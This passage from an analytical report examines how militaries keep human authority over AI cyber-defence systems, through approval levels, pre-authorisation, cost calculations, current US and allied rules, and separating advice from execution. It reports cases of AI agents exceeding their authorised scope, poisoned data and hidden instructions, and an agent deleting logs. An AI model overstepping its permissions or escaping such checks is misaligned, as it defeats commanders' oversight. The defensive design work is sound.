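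| Level | Pre-authorisation with a veto, for most machines | Approval of each action | Advice only at first, then approval |

Working through the table tends to split proposals into smaller ones. Suppose 37 of the 40 computers are office machines and three pass on urgent fuel requests. The system can isolate the 37 under pre-authorisation, while the three wait for an officer who knows what units are expecting that night. The case for isolating all 40 rests on one inference from one foreign address. The commander might therefore let the system isolate the first ten office machines and hold the other 27 until a reviewer has properly examined one of them.

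Proposal (b) also has a smaller version, in which operators block only the traffic between the ally's link and the suspect machines and leave the shipment data flowing. The two forces could agree in peacetime that either may apply such a block for half an hour, provided it phones the other immediately. Cutting the whole link would still need approval from someone who can speak for the alliance.

The AI's evidence on (c) suggests only that the server abroad directs the intrusion, so at first the software should just set out the evidence it has and what is missing. If intelligence staff establish who owns and uses the server, and a commander obtains a mission order, planners can prepare a specific action for that commander to approve. Step (a) is quick, reversible and taken at home. Once operators have carried it out, the server has fewer machines to command, so waiting to decide on (c) is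 less risky.

### The objection from speed

People who want fewer approvals have a serious case. CrowdStrike, a security company, measures how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second one. In its 2026 threat report it put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. A reviewer who needs ten minutes would be in time for the average case and far too late for the fastest. (CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and it can count only the ones it sees.)

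The time that defenders have before an intrusion has shrunk as well. An article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of security researchers. It measures the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. The tracker's projections put it under an hour later in 2026 and under a minute by 2028. The clock doesn't measure how fast intruders spread once inside, but it implies that patches will more often come too late and that defenders will have to rely more on containment.

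The number of attacks makes the problem worse than speed alone would. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described a Pentagon tabletop exercise in which technology companies considered how to respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each proposed response, reviewing a thousand takes about 83 hours. Twenty reviewers would still need more than four hours, which is too long a delay to fix by training them to read faster.

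In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) go further and argue that some attacks move too fast even for a person who only supervises. The two researchers, who work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, also doubt that a hurried person chooses well. They describe much of present practice as responses fixed in advance, guesses and reflexes, some of which do more damage than the attack.

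The Cipher Brief article adds that a review which cannot really check anything is the worst of both options, because it delays a force without protecting it. One of its examples, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. This satisfied the rule that an American must make the change, but did not remove the risk that the rule was meant to address.

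These arguments are persuasive for containment inside a force's own network, but they have very little bearing on proposal (c). A force has reason to isolate computers quickly when an intruder can spread in 27 seconds. But the foreign server will usually still be there an hour later, and if the intruder has moved to another one by then, a hasty strike would have achieved little anyway. The Cipher Brief article similarly limits its case for autonomy to a specific class of decisions.

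An intruder who learns what triggers automatic isolation can also imitate the trigger and make the force disconnect its own computers. The speed objection therefore supports automatic action only with a cap on how much the system may do before a person looks.

### The DISA plan and Project Griffin

In a request published in NC DEFTECH's *DIU Solicitation* (2020), the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked for AI-driven consoles that would help analysts make decisions at machine speed. Newer plans go beyond helping with decisions.

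Brian Hermann, who runs cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), wants to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive cyber operator's daily work. MeriTalk reported that he told the TechNet Cyber conference the Defense Department needs AI tools that make some defensive decisions on the spot. Under his plan, people would first review and approve the response rules that an AI writes, and later, once they trust the rules, let them take effect immediately. He doesn't expect the rules to be perfect, and he doesn't think the department is ready to let AI decide by itself at scale. He worries that an adversary could poison or hijack the system, and that nobody yet knows how to accredit its decisions.

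Hermann's 80% is a target for the share of daily work to automate, and no published measurement supports it. An operator could spend most of the day sorting logs and closing duplicate alerts without reaching a decision that needs a commander. Automating 80% of the work might therefore remove hardly any approvals or nearly all of them, depending on which tasks are automated. His two-step path also changes what people approve. In the first step they judge a proposed rule before it takes effect, and in the second they learn about it afterwards.

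Under Project Griffin, the Army wants a system that can act on threats itself, called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), for its part of the military network. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON must take in security alerts, tell real threats from false ones, and carry out defensive steps such as isolating computers or blocking traffic once conditions meet set thresholds. Isolating computers is almost exactly the step in proposal (a), except that IRON would not have to wait for a person's answer.

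The August 2026 solicitation also asks for controls, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. Administrators must be able to set and audit the confidence thresholds that trigger each level of response. They must have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses the system's commands. The system must keep a complete record of every action. Its commands cover seven functions so far, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

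These requirements are sensible, but each has a gap. A kill switch for pending actions is useful only if the actions stay pending long enough for somebody to notice them. Undoing an action can reconnect a computer, but a unit that missed a fuel delivery while the computer was offline will still have missed it. A confidence threshold sorts actions by the system's confidence, but the sorting procedure must account for what happens when the system is wrong. A threshold that suits a ten-minute firewall block would be reckless for a patch on a machine that controls fuel pumps.

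The Army is still at an early stage. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). No results are public, and the listed controls are what the Army asked for. Pugh has said that the agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and he acknowledged open policy and legal questions. Lieutenant General Eubank, whose command will run the system, asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act (The Vanguard USA, *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*).

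Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, pointed out that adversaries can attack the software agents that have the power to act, a problem that no approval level solves. He told suppliers that vulnerable agents moving around the network would leave the Army worse off. He called the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face a "reality check", and noted that nobody had intended it.

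### Pre-authorisation

The main reply to the speed objection is to have the commander decide earlier. Under pre-authorisation, the commander considers isolation in advance, without time pressure and with a lawyer and a logistics officer present, so the system can act at night without waiting for approval. Whether this keeps control with people depends on how tightly the order is written.

Its *scope* must define what the system may do, where, how often and on what evidence. For the supply network, an order might let the system isolate up to ten computers in any hour, provided that each has contacted an address on a list kept by intelligence staff and that a second sensor confirms the contact. The order would exclude by name the three computers that carry urgent fuel requests. It would also require the system to refer an eleventh computer to a reviewer instead of waiting for the next hour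 to begin.

An order needs two kinds of *expiry*. Each isolation might end after four hours unless an operator renews it. The whole order might lapse after 30 days unless the commander signs it again, since it could otherwise stay in force after the threat has passed and the officer who signed it has left. It should lapse sooner if the supplier changes the model or engineers connect the network to something new, because the commander approved the behaviour of a particular system in particular surroundings.

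*Rollback* means that operators can return to the earlier state and have practised doing so. For isolated computers, someone also has to send on or withdraw the waiting requests. An action that nobody has managed to reverse in an exercise shouldn't count as reversible.

The *named owner* is a person with authority over the affected network, with a deputy for nights and leave. The system notifies the owner each time it acts. If the owner moves to another post, the successor reads the order and signs it or lets it lapse. An office or governance board can advise on the limits, but it is hard to question a board about why it considered a limit of ten computers an hour safe.

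Whether a pre-authorised action is still a human decision is disputed. Jones-Heath's principle that a human must always make the decision fits pre-authorisation only if deciding in advance counts. It does under the definition that Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, give in *Losing the Loop*. They describe meaningful involvement as the lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either when the decision must be made or through authority over the design. At the fourth of their five levels of autonomy, the system selects and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people hold their authority "upstream", in design and authorisation.

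The same scholars describe three drawbacks of this arrangement, which are that people no longer deliberate at the moment of action, that they defer to a system because it seems reliable, and that responsibility spreads over everyone who helped build and approve it. They think the danger comes more from weak human engagement than from autonomy itself. That view is plausible but hard to apply, because engagement tends to fade once a system runs well.

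The commander has decided on a rule, but nobody has decided that this particular computer should go offline tonight. People already accept similar arrangements, such as a standing order to close a gate when an alarm sounds, without treating the closing as the gate's decision. The comparison holds as long as the condition is as plain as an alarm. The commander can picture what would trigger the rule "Isolate a computer that contacts a listed address", and two officers would apply it in the same way. Under the rule "Isolate a computer if the system is 90% confident that it is compromised", the commander leaves the difficult assessment to the model and agrees in advance to act on the result.

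A force can test whether an order reflects the commander's own decision or delegates a judgement to the system. Before signing, the commander could review twenty past incidents, say for each whether the order would lead to isolation and whether that would be right, and then compare the answers with what the system does. If the commander predicts the results well, the decision to sign covers them. If the results are a surprise, the commander has delegated a judgement, which may still be acceptable for office computers but should be called delegation.

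The veto deserves the same scepticism. A 60-second window to stop an action is a real safeguard if an operator is watching three pending isolations and knows what the affected machines do. If 200 are pending at three in the morning, the actions are effectively automatic, and the force should rate them that way.

### What waiting costs and what review saves

A simple calculation can help people choose among the levels of human involvement that law and delegated authority allow, but it can't justify a level they rule out. A network owner who calculates that disabling the foreign server would be worthwhile still has no mission order, and in an armed conflict the duties under Article 57 apply to an attack whatever the result.

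Let *p* be the chance that the alert is right, and *L* the loss during the delay if it is. Waiting for a reviewer then costs *p* × *L* on average, since the delay does harm only when the intrusion is real. Let *F* be the cost of a wrong action, and *c* the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. A review saves *c* × (1 − *p*) × *F*. It is worth having when

*c* × (1 − *p*) × *F* > *p* × *L*

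In an example with illustrative numbers, *p* is 0.9 and *L* is 30 arbitrary units of harm, so waiting causes 27 units of harm. A wrong isolation causes 10 units, and a strike on the wrong server causes 1,000.

| Action | Cost of a wrong action | Review saves, catch rate 0.8 | Review saves, catch rate 0.25 | Waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the computers | 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Disable the server | 1,000 | 80 | 25 | 27 |

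Even a perfect reviewer would save only 1 on the computers, so the system should isolate them first and people should check afterwards. For the server, the right choice depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 80% saves nearly three times what the delay loses, while one who catches 25% saves slightly less than the delay loses. The break-even point is 27%. A force that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether its approval step does any good, but it can estimate that rate in exercises.

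The calculation behind the figure of 25 compares acting after a review with acting at once. It leaves out the option of not acting, so it doesn't justify disabling the server without review. An immediate strike has an expected loss from error of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and disabling the right server would have to bring a gain of more than 111 to make up for that. If the only reviewers available catch a quarter of the mistakes, the force should find better reviewers or leave the server alone.

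Using the same *L* for both actions also makes the case for speed look stronger than it is. Once operators have isolated the computers, the loss from a delay over the server might be 5 instead of 30. Waiting then loses 4.5, much less than the 25 that even the poor reviewer saves. The same calculation also supports splitting the 40 computers. If wrongly isolating a machine that carries urgent fuel requests causes a loss of 400, a good reviewer saves 32, which is more than the 27 lost by waiting.

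The number most likely to be wrong is *p*, the chance that a given alert is right. Pugh said that Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity at a success rate of roughly 90%, as The Vanguard USA reported. If he means the share of hostile activity that the platform catches, *p* could be far below 0.9. For example, if 100 of 100,000 connections are hostile, a system that catches 90% of them flags 90. If it also flags 1% of the harmless connections, that adds 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are right, so *p* is about 0.08. At that value, the loss from waiting to isolate a computer is about 2.5, while a good reviewer prevents a loss of about 7.3, so the office machines should wait for a person's decision instead of going offline at once.

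Reviewers also reject some correct alerts, which the sum leaves out. If a reviewer rejects 5% of correct alerts and letting a real intrusion run causes a loss of 200 units, the expected loss from review rises by 9 units at *p* = 0.9. This doesn't change either answer in the table for a good reviewer, but it would matter in a close case.

Booker and Musman built a fuller version of this comparison, in which the defender must act repeatedly without seeing the true state of the network. Their example has four machines, two of them targets and two between the attacker and the targets, with sensors that sometimes report wrongly. The defender earns 10 points for each turn in which the attacker takes no target and loses 800 if the attacker takes one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one of the machines in between, or 50 for resetting everything. The program keeps a running estimate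 of which machines the attacker holds, simulates possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total.

If later turns are ignored, resetting a machine is worthwhile once the chance that it will prevent the loss of a target reaches about 4% (30 divided by 800). With these values, the defender should act on quite weak evidence. The full solution also accounts for later turns and can be far more complicated. Some of the plans had more than 100,000 branching points, and the researchers doubt that a person in a hurry could match them.

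The paper also describes its point values as somewhat arbitrary, which is fine in a demonstration but would be a serious problem in use. If a reset carried a penalty of 300 points instead of 30, the threshold would rise from about 4% to 37.5%. Whoever sets the values therefore makes most of the later decisions in advance. A commander who signs off on them after talking to the logistics staff is giving a kind of pre-authorisation, but if an engineer fills them in to get the program running, the engineer makes those decisions without anyone noticing.

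### The rules as they stand

No public American rule assigns cyber actions to levels in this way. The Pentagon's weapons directive, 3000.09, calls for systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It therefore does not cover a program that isolates computers or disables a foreign server.

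The newer texts lean towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which the American military chooses what to strike. The doctrine is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg News reviewed it and, in a report carried by NDTV, quoted a passage that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

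A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Without a list like the one in the sorting procedure, it is unclear which decisions this assurance covers. For example, isolating 40 computers on a supply network might be routine on most nights but critical on the night before an offensive.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026 (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year afterward (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive was publicly known by early November, although the Pentagon could have issued one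 quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It is therefore unknown whether the update will keep the cyber exclusion.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A system that acts at once and reports afterwards could meet that standard, so the memorandum doesn't require approval before an action. It does hold commanders and agency heads accountable, but only in a passage about civil liberties, privacy and the lawful use of AI, not military judgement in general. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, regards even those protections as lip service, as the headline of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) suggests.

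An American instruction on software development, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Patching is one of IRON's seven functions. If IRON writes a patch itself, the instruction may well require a person to approve it, but the requirement probably doesn't apply when IRON installs a supplier's finished patch. Congress may add more requirements. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the panel's approval alone doesn't make them law.

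The Pentagon's own cyber strategy might have filled some of the gap. On 2 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that the strategy was close to publication and that officials had said it would emphasize offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. It doesn't appear to have come out by late October.

General principles may also have little influence on real projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects for a review published on 14 October 2026. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's 2021 tenets on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, although the memorandum's idea of control depends on monitoring. KJZZ's *The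 Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the review's director, who pointed out that the tenets are only a memo. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

British policy is more explicit that people can keep control without approving each action. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It also argues that real-time supervision can be the wrong requirement, for example when a ship's defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. The ministry leaves the right degree of control to be decided case by case, which is compatible with the sorting procedure but doesn't show how any particular decision should be sorted.

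NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They require clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. As with the American memorandum, having a person intervene after the system has started to act can be enough to satisfy them. They also don't specify who may cut a link that two members share, so for proposal (b) the allies would have to agree on a procedure, preferably in advance.

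## Building a system that can advise but not act

Suppose the two allies agree that only a designated senior officer may cut the link between their networks. The agreement has little force if the AI uses an account that can also cut it. Engineers can tell the AI to wait for approval, but a language model may misread or fail to follow the instruction. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, DefenseScoop reported. It is safer to give the AI no means of acting and have a separate program carry out the action after checking for a valid approval.

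This design is based on two old principles of computer security. *Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. *Separation of duties* means splitting a sensitive task among several people or roles so that nobody can abuse it alone. Both are in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

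The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) applies the same principles to AI agents. The directorate wrote it with the US National Security Agency and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent cut an ally's link. An advisory AI has less power than an agent, but it reads much of the same data and can make many of the same mistakes, so most of their advice applies to it too.

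### Reading data and writing recommendations

In the logistics-network case, the AI needs traffic records and a list of which services use which connection, but not an account on the equipment that carries the traffic. Engineers can send copies of the records to a separate data store and let the AI read only those. They can go further with a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data through in only one direction, which NIST includes among its safeguards. Even an AI under an intruder's control could not send a command back along that path. The drawback is that the AI can't query a particular machine for more detail, so a reviewer has to fetch it.

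Read access needs limits as well. NIST warns that software with more privileges than its user may indirectly give the user those privileges. A reviewer with no clearance for an ally's troop movements could learn about them by asking an AI that can read everything. The AI's read credentials should also expire when the task ends, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, because an intruder who steals a permanent password can use it for months.

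The AI then has to state its recommendation precisely enough that people know exactly what they are approving. "Sever connectivity with the partner pending investigation" doesn't specify which connection, for how long or by what method. A fixed record settles these points. For proposal (b), it might read as follows, with illustrative details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Block all traffic in both directions |
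| Target | Port 3 on gateway 7, which carries the main link to the ally |
| Duration | Two hours |
| Expected effect | Closes the intruder's probable way in; stops shipment data for both forces |
| Way to undo it | Reload the saved settings, send a test message, phone the ally's duty officer |

The record should also list the data, model and processing steps that produced it (its *provenance*). Once the AI has submitted the record, nobody edits it. A reviewer who finds a mistake can attach a note or ask for a new record with a new number. Where possible, the entry for the expected effect should come from the engineers' own list of services, since an AI that is wrong about the intrusion may also be wrong about what depends on the link.

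The record contains no command that a machine would carry out on receipt. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) likewise ask that models produce structured outputs instead of executable commands.

### Approving and carrying out the action

At 02:25 in the invented case, the officer with authority over the link approves the record after logging in with a personal smart card and a PIN. A shared account for the night shift would be unsuitable because nobody could tell afterwards who had used it.

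The approval must apply only to this record. The approval program calculates a short code from the record's contents, and changing even one character would produce a different code. The officer's card then signs the code together with an expiry time, here 02:45, and a number that makes the approval valid only once. The program should also generate the text on the officer's screen directly from the record. If the AI writes a separate summary, it might not match the record the officer signs.

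A separate execution service receives the record and the approval. It should be a small conventional program with no language model, and hold the only routine credentials for changing the gateway. Before it blocks the port, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the officer has authority over this type of action, that the approval is unused and still in force, and that the code matches the record. If any check fails, it does nothing and alerts the duty staff.

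The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check permission once, at start-up, and keep relying on that result after circumstances change. To avoid this, the execution service has to make these checks at the moment of action, so that the officer can still withdraw the approval at 02:30.

The Army's planned IRON system would act through existing security tools such as Microsoft Defender, according to DefenseScoop. An advisory system could use the same tools to isolate a computer, but the execution service would hold the credentials and the AI would have none. A person watching the screen might see almost no difference between the two designs.

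### When the target changes after approval

At 02:31, while operators are phoning the ally, the AI finds the suspicious traffic on a backup link and proposes blocking port 5 instead of port 3. The execution service rejects the change because the new record doesn't match the approved code, even though the officer has already agreed to cut "the ally's link".

This refusal matters in the invented case because port 5 also carries the ally's requests for medical supplies. The officer accepted two hours without shipment data but never considered the medical requests. The new record has to go back for approval, and the service should suspend the old approval in the meantime. If the intruder isn't using port 3, blocking it at 02:40 would cut a healthy link without stopping the intruder.

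A change of method needs a new approval for the same reason. Operators could also stop the traffic by cancelling the digital certificates that the ally's machines use to identify themselves. This would work just as fast, but restoring the link might take a day because new certificates would have to be issued, while reloading the port settings takes minutes.

The case is harder when the network changes but the record doesn't. If engineers move the medical requests onto port 3 at 02:28, the code still matches, but the consequences are now different. The service can check a few conditions listed in the record, such as which services use the port, and refuse if they have changed. It can't check everything that might matter, which is a good reason to let approvals expire after minutes instead of hours.

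All this takes time, and an intruder might switch links faster than an officer can approve new records. If that seems likely, the first record can cover both ports and list the effects of blocking each, so that the officer knowingly approves a broader action. Letting the software extend a narrow approval to the second port would be even faster, but the officer would not have decided to block that port.

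### A second approver and a protected log

The execution service can require two signatures for serious actions. NIST calls this dual authorisation, or two-person control, and suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response. Proposal (c) should need two approvers if it reaches that stage. For (b), a second signature makes sense for cutting the link completely, but probably not for a half-hour block on a few machines.

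NIST recommends two-person control to protect against insiders, but it may protect less against honest mistakes. Suppose each approver catches half of the wrong proposals. Together they catch 75% if their mistakes are independent, but only 50% if both rely on the same AI summary and miss the same things. The second approver for (b) should therefore be someone with different knowledge, such as a liaison officer who knows the ally's shipments.

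The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several AI agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a human approve high-stakes actions. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that an action is sound if they run on the same model or read the same data. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a civilian system for power grids, railways and air traffic. It gives the last check to a regulatory officer, who assesses whether the final decision meets established standards and so looks for a different kind of mistake than the operator does. But this is a conceptual design, and a military control room may have no such officer on duty at night.

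Engineers also need a way to cut the link by hand if the execution service breaks down. NIST provides for an override in emergencies, such as a threat to life or to a critical mission, as long as the organisation has defined the conditions and the system records each use. The AI must have no access to the override, because it could use it to bypass the separation between advising and acting.

Finally, a log that the AI cannot alter has to record the recommendation, the approval or refusal, and what the execution service did. In an invented example from the Australian guidance, an agent that installs security patches has broad permission to change files. Someone without the proper authority asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

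The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring human approval for every request to delete log entries. NIST adds that the staff who manage access rights should not also manage the audit records. For (b), the gateway should report separately that port 3 closed, since the execution service's entry might be wrong. Auditors can use these records to study how people made their decisions.

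### Four properties of a system under human authority

Wei and Shu describe more generally what such a system should do. They use the term *decision sovereignty* for a state's ability to keep control of an AI-supported decision even when a commercial company supplies the model. They wrote after a public dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use. They worry that a supplier with no command authority can still influence decisions by changing a model, restricting what it will answer or withdrawing it. In their view, human authority depends on four properties of the system, and having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee it.

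*Contestability* means that authorised staff can reject or override the AI's output without breaking the workflow. For proposal (b), the officer should be able to write a narrower order and send it through the same execution service. A "refuse" button isn't enough if the case then stays blocked until somebody accepts a recommendation. Contestability is probably the easiest of the four to test, because an exercise can measure how much longer it takes to refuse or change a proposal than to accept it.

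*Traceability* means that staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. If the AI recommends cutting the link on Tuesday after advising against it on Monday, they can check whether the network or the model changed. But a list of inputs doesn't explain how the model reached its advice. The log also has to keep the original output, since rerunning the model may not reproduce it.

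Under the *escalation* property, ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review. High-consequence cases are easy to identify by rule, for example by sending every record that targets an allied link to the officer responsible for the alliance. Ambiguous cases are much harder to identify. If escalation depends on the AI's stated confidence, a wrong recommendation made with high confidence stays with the most junior reviewer. The six agencies want designers or operators, not the AI, to decide when an action needs human approval. Escalation should therefore depend mainly on the action and the target, with low stated confidence as an additional reason to involve someone senior.

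*Non-self-execution* means that a model's output cannot directly trigger an action that is "kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential". The other three properties depend on this one, because the right to reject advice is of little use after the system has acted on it. A force still has to decide action by action where the prohibition applies. Cutting an ally's link may well be strategically consequential, while isolating 40 office computers probably isn't. The word "directly" is also a weak point, since an output can lead to an action through another program.

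The paper is a design proposal and reports no test. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and leave ways of measuring decision sovereignty to future research. They also withhold the internal methods of their architecture as trade secrets, so outsiders can't evaluate it from the paper. The four properties work well as a checklist for buyers and engineers, but nobody has shown that commanders make better decisions with a system that has all four.

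### How advice turns into action

The separation can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, often starting with a permission that somebody grants for convenience. For example, reviewers get tired of copying details between programs, so an engineer gives the AI an account that can change firewall settings "for testing", and nobody takes it away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

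NIST recommends regularly reviewing who holds which privileges and removing those no longer needed. Such a review would find the forgotten test account, but it could easily miss a second way for the AI to act. Suppose the AI publishes a list of suspicious addresses for analysts to read, and another team sets its firewall to check the list every five minutes and block every address on it. The AI still has read-only access, but its advice now takes effect without approval. If it adds the ally's gateway to the list, the firewall cuts the link. A review therefore has to check where the AI's output goes as well as which accounts it holds.

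Hermann's plan at DISA would make a similar change deliberately, by eventually letting AI-written rules take effect immediately. That is easier to defend, because an identifiable official can set limits and answer for the change through pre-authorisation. In the firewall example, both teams may be unaware that they have given the AI power to act.

Approving several actions as a bundle also weakens the decision. If the AI presents (a), (b) and (c) as one "containment package", an officer who wants the computers isolated quickly must either accept the strike on the foreign server too or delay everything. The execution service should require a separate record for each action that differs from the others in its effects, evidence or method of reversal. Forty office computers can reasonably share a record, as long as the officer can remove one without starting again.

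A timer can also replace the officer's decision if silence counts as consent. An armed force may choose that arrangement for some actions, as it does under pre-authorisation with a veto, but it shouldn't call the arrangement approval. An officer who is on another call at 02:25 has not agreed to cut the link. When time runs out on a proposal that needs approval, the system should leave the link alone and call a deputy. The deputy has to be someone who can be reached at that hour, because waiting can also do harm if the intruder is still using the link.

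Staff may also be unable to work when the tool is off. An officer who doubts the AI's advice can refuse it, but will have no other basis for a decision if nobody on the shift can read the traffic records without the AI. Wei and Shu want systems to have a fallback mode and models that a force can replace, mainly in case a supplier withdraws. They accept that a system that shuts down may be safer than one that keeps running without controls, but they consider it brittle if there is nothing to replace it. For (b), the fallback might need only a current diagram of the link, a written procedure for blocking it, the ally's telephone number, and somebody who has done it before.

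### When the AI reads false data

An adversary doesn't need to break the separation if it can influence what the AI recommends. It might corrupt training data or sensor readings, or hide instructions in text that the AI processes. In the logistics-network case, false records could make it look as if the intruder came in through the ally's link when the intruder is really using a stolen password. The AI recommends cutting the link, the officer approves, and the execution service verifies the signatures and cuts it. The two forces then lose their shared shipment data, which may have been the adversary's aim.

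The separation still has some value here, because the corrupted AI can't cut the link itself and a person has a chance to notice the mistake. But an approval proves only that an authorised person agreed to a particular record. Similarly, digital signatures on the data can show that nobody altered a sensor's report on the way, but not that the sensor was working properly or that the traffic it saw was what it seemed.

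The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking the critical parts of an output against several sources. The sources have to be independent, so two analysis programs that read the same sensor count as one, however well they agree. For (b), the reviewer could phone the ally's staff and ask what the ally's gateway recorded. The call might take ten minutes, and the ally's records could also be false, but for that an adversary would have had to plant consistent false evidence in two separate networks.

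Efforts to give AI better data can make this harder. MeriTalk reported that DISA is bringing its cyber security and operational data together in one environment, which Hermann regards as the foundation for AI-enabled operations. Analysts could then spot patterns they couldn't see when the data was kept in separate offices. But a false record in the shared store could mislead every tool that reads from it, and agreement among those tools would then give people false reassurance.

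False data can also lead the AI to recommend nothing. If an adversary makes hostile traffic look routine, the AI produces no record, and neither the officer nor the execution service has anything to check. Staff can find such an intrusion only if they also check traffic the AI hasn't flagged, for instance by examining a random sample each day with other tools.

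## Presenting the analysis so that a person can judge it

An officer who signs the record for port 3 knows exactly what will happen to the port, but can't tell from the record whether blocking it is wise. To judge that, the officer needs the analysis behind the proposal, including where it could be wrong.

The Army already uses software to prepare such briefings. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes two tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, that let soldiers query a large store of network data in ordinary language and turn the results into briefings for commanders. A captain who works on the platform explained that soldiers used to dig through data to find a threat and now assess "an already-identified threat". This saves a lot of searching, but a commander who receives an identified threat will naturally turn to how to respond and may never check whether it really is a threat.

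### What a usable recommendation contains

American intelligence analysts have worked under rules for this problem for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the office's page *IC Analytic Standards*.

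The directive requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. In the logistics-network case, the information is that sensors recorded 40 computers contacting one foreign address. The AI's assumption is that no approved software would make them do so, and its judgement, based on both, is that the server directs the intrusion. If a briefing combines all three in one sentence, a reviewer will have trouble finding the assumption, which is the weakest part. When a conclusion depends on an assumption, ODNI wants analysts to state the assumption openly and explain what follows if it is wrong.

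These rules apply to intelligence products, and they deal mainly with assessing a situation. A commander also needs options and their likely side effects. Here is a poor version of the advice on proposal (c), with illustrative details:

> Threat confirmed. Hostile command server identified abroad. Confidence: HIGH (94%). Recommended action: disable server immediately to neutralise intrusion. No collateral effects identified. Time remaining: 15 minutes.

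The recommendation is short and easy to read, but a reader can check almost nothing in it. The 94% could be the chance that the traffic is malicious, that the server directs it, that the server's owner is hostile, or that disabling the server would stop the intruder. The first could be nearly certain while the last is a guess. "No collateral effects identified" would be true even if nobody had looked for any. The recommendation also gives no reason for the deadline.

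A better version, from the same night and just as illustrative, might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The foreign server is likely (55–80%) sending commands to computers on the supply network. Who controls it is unknown. |
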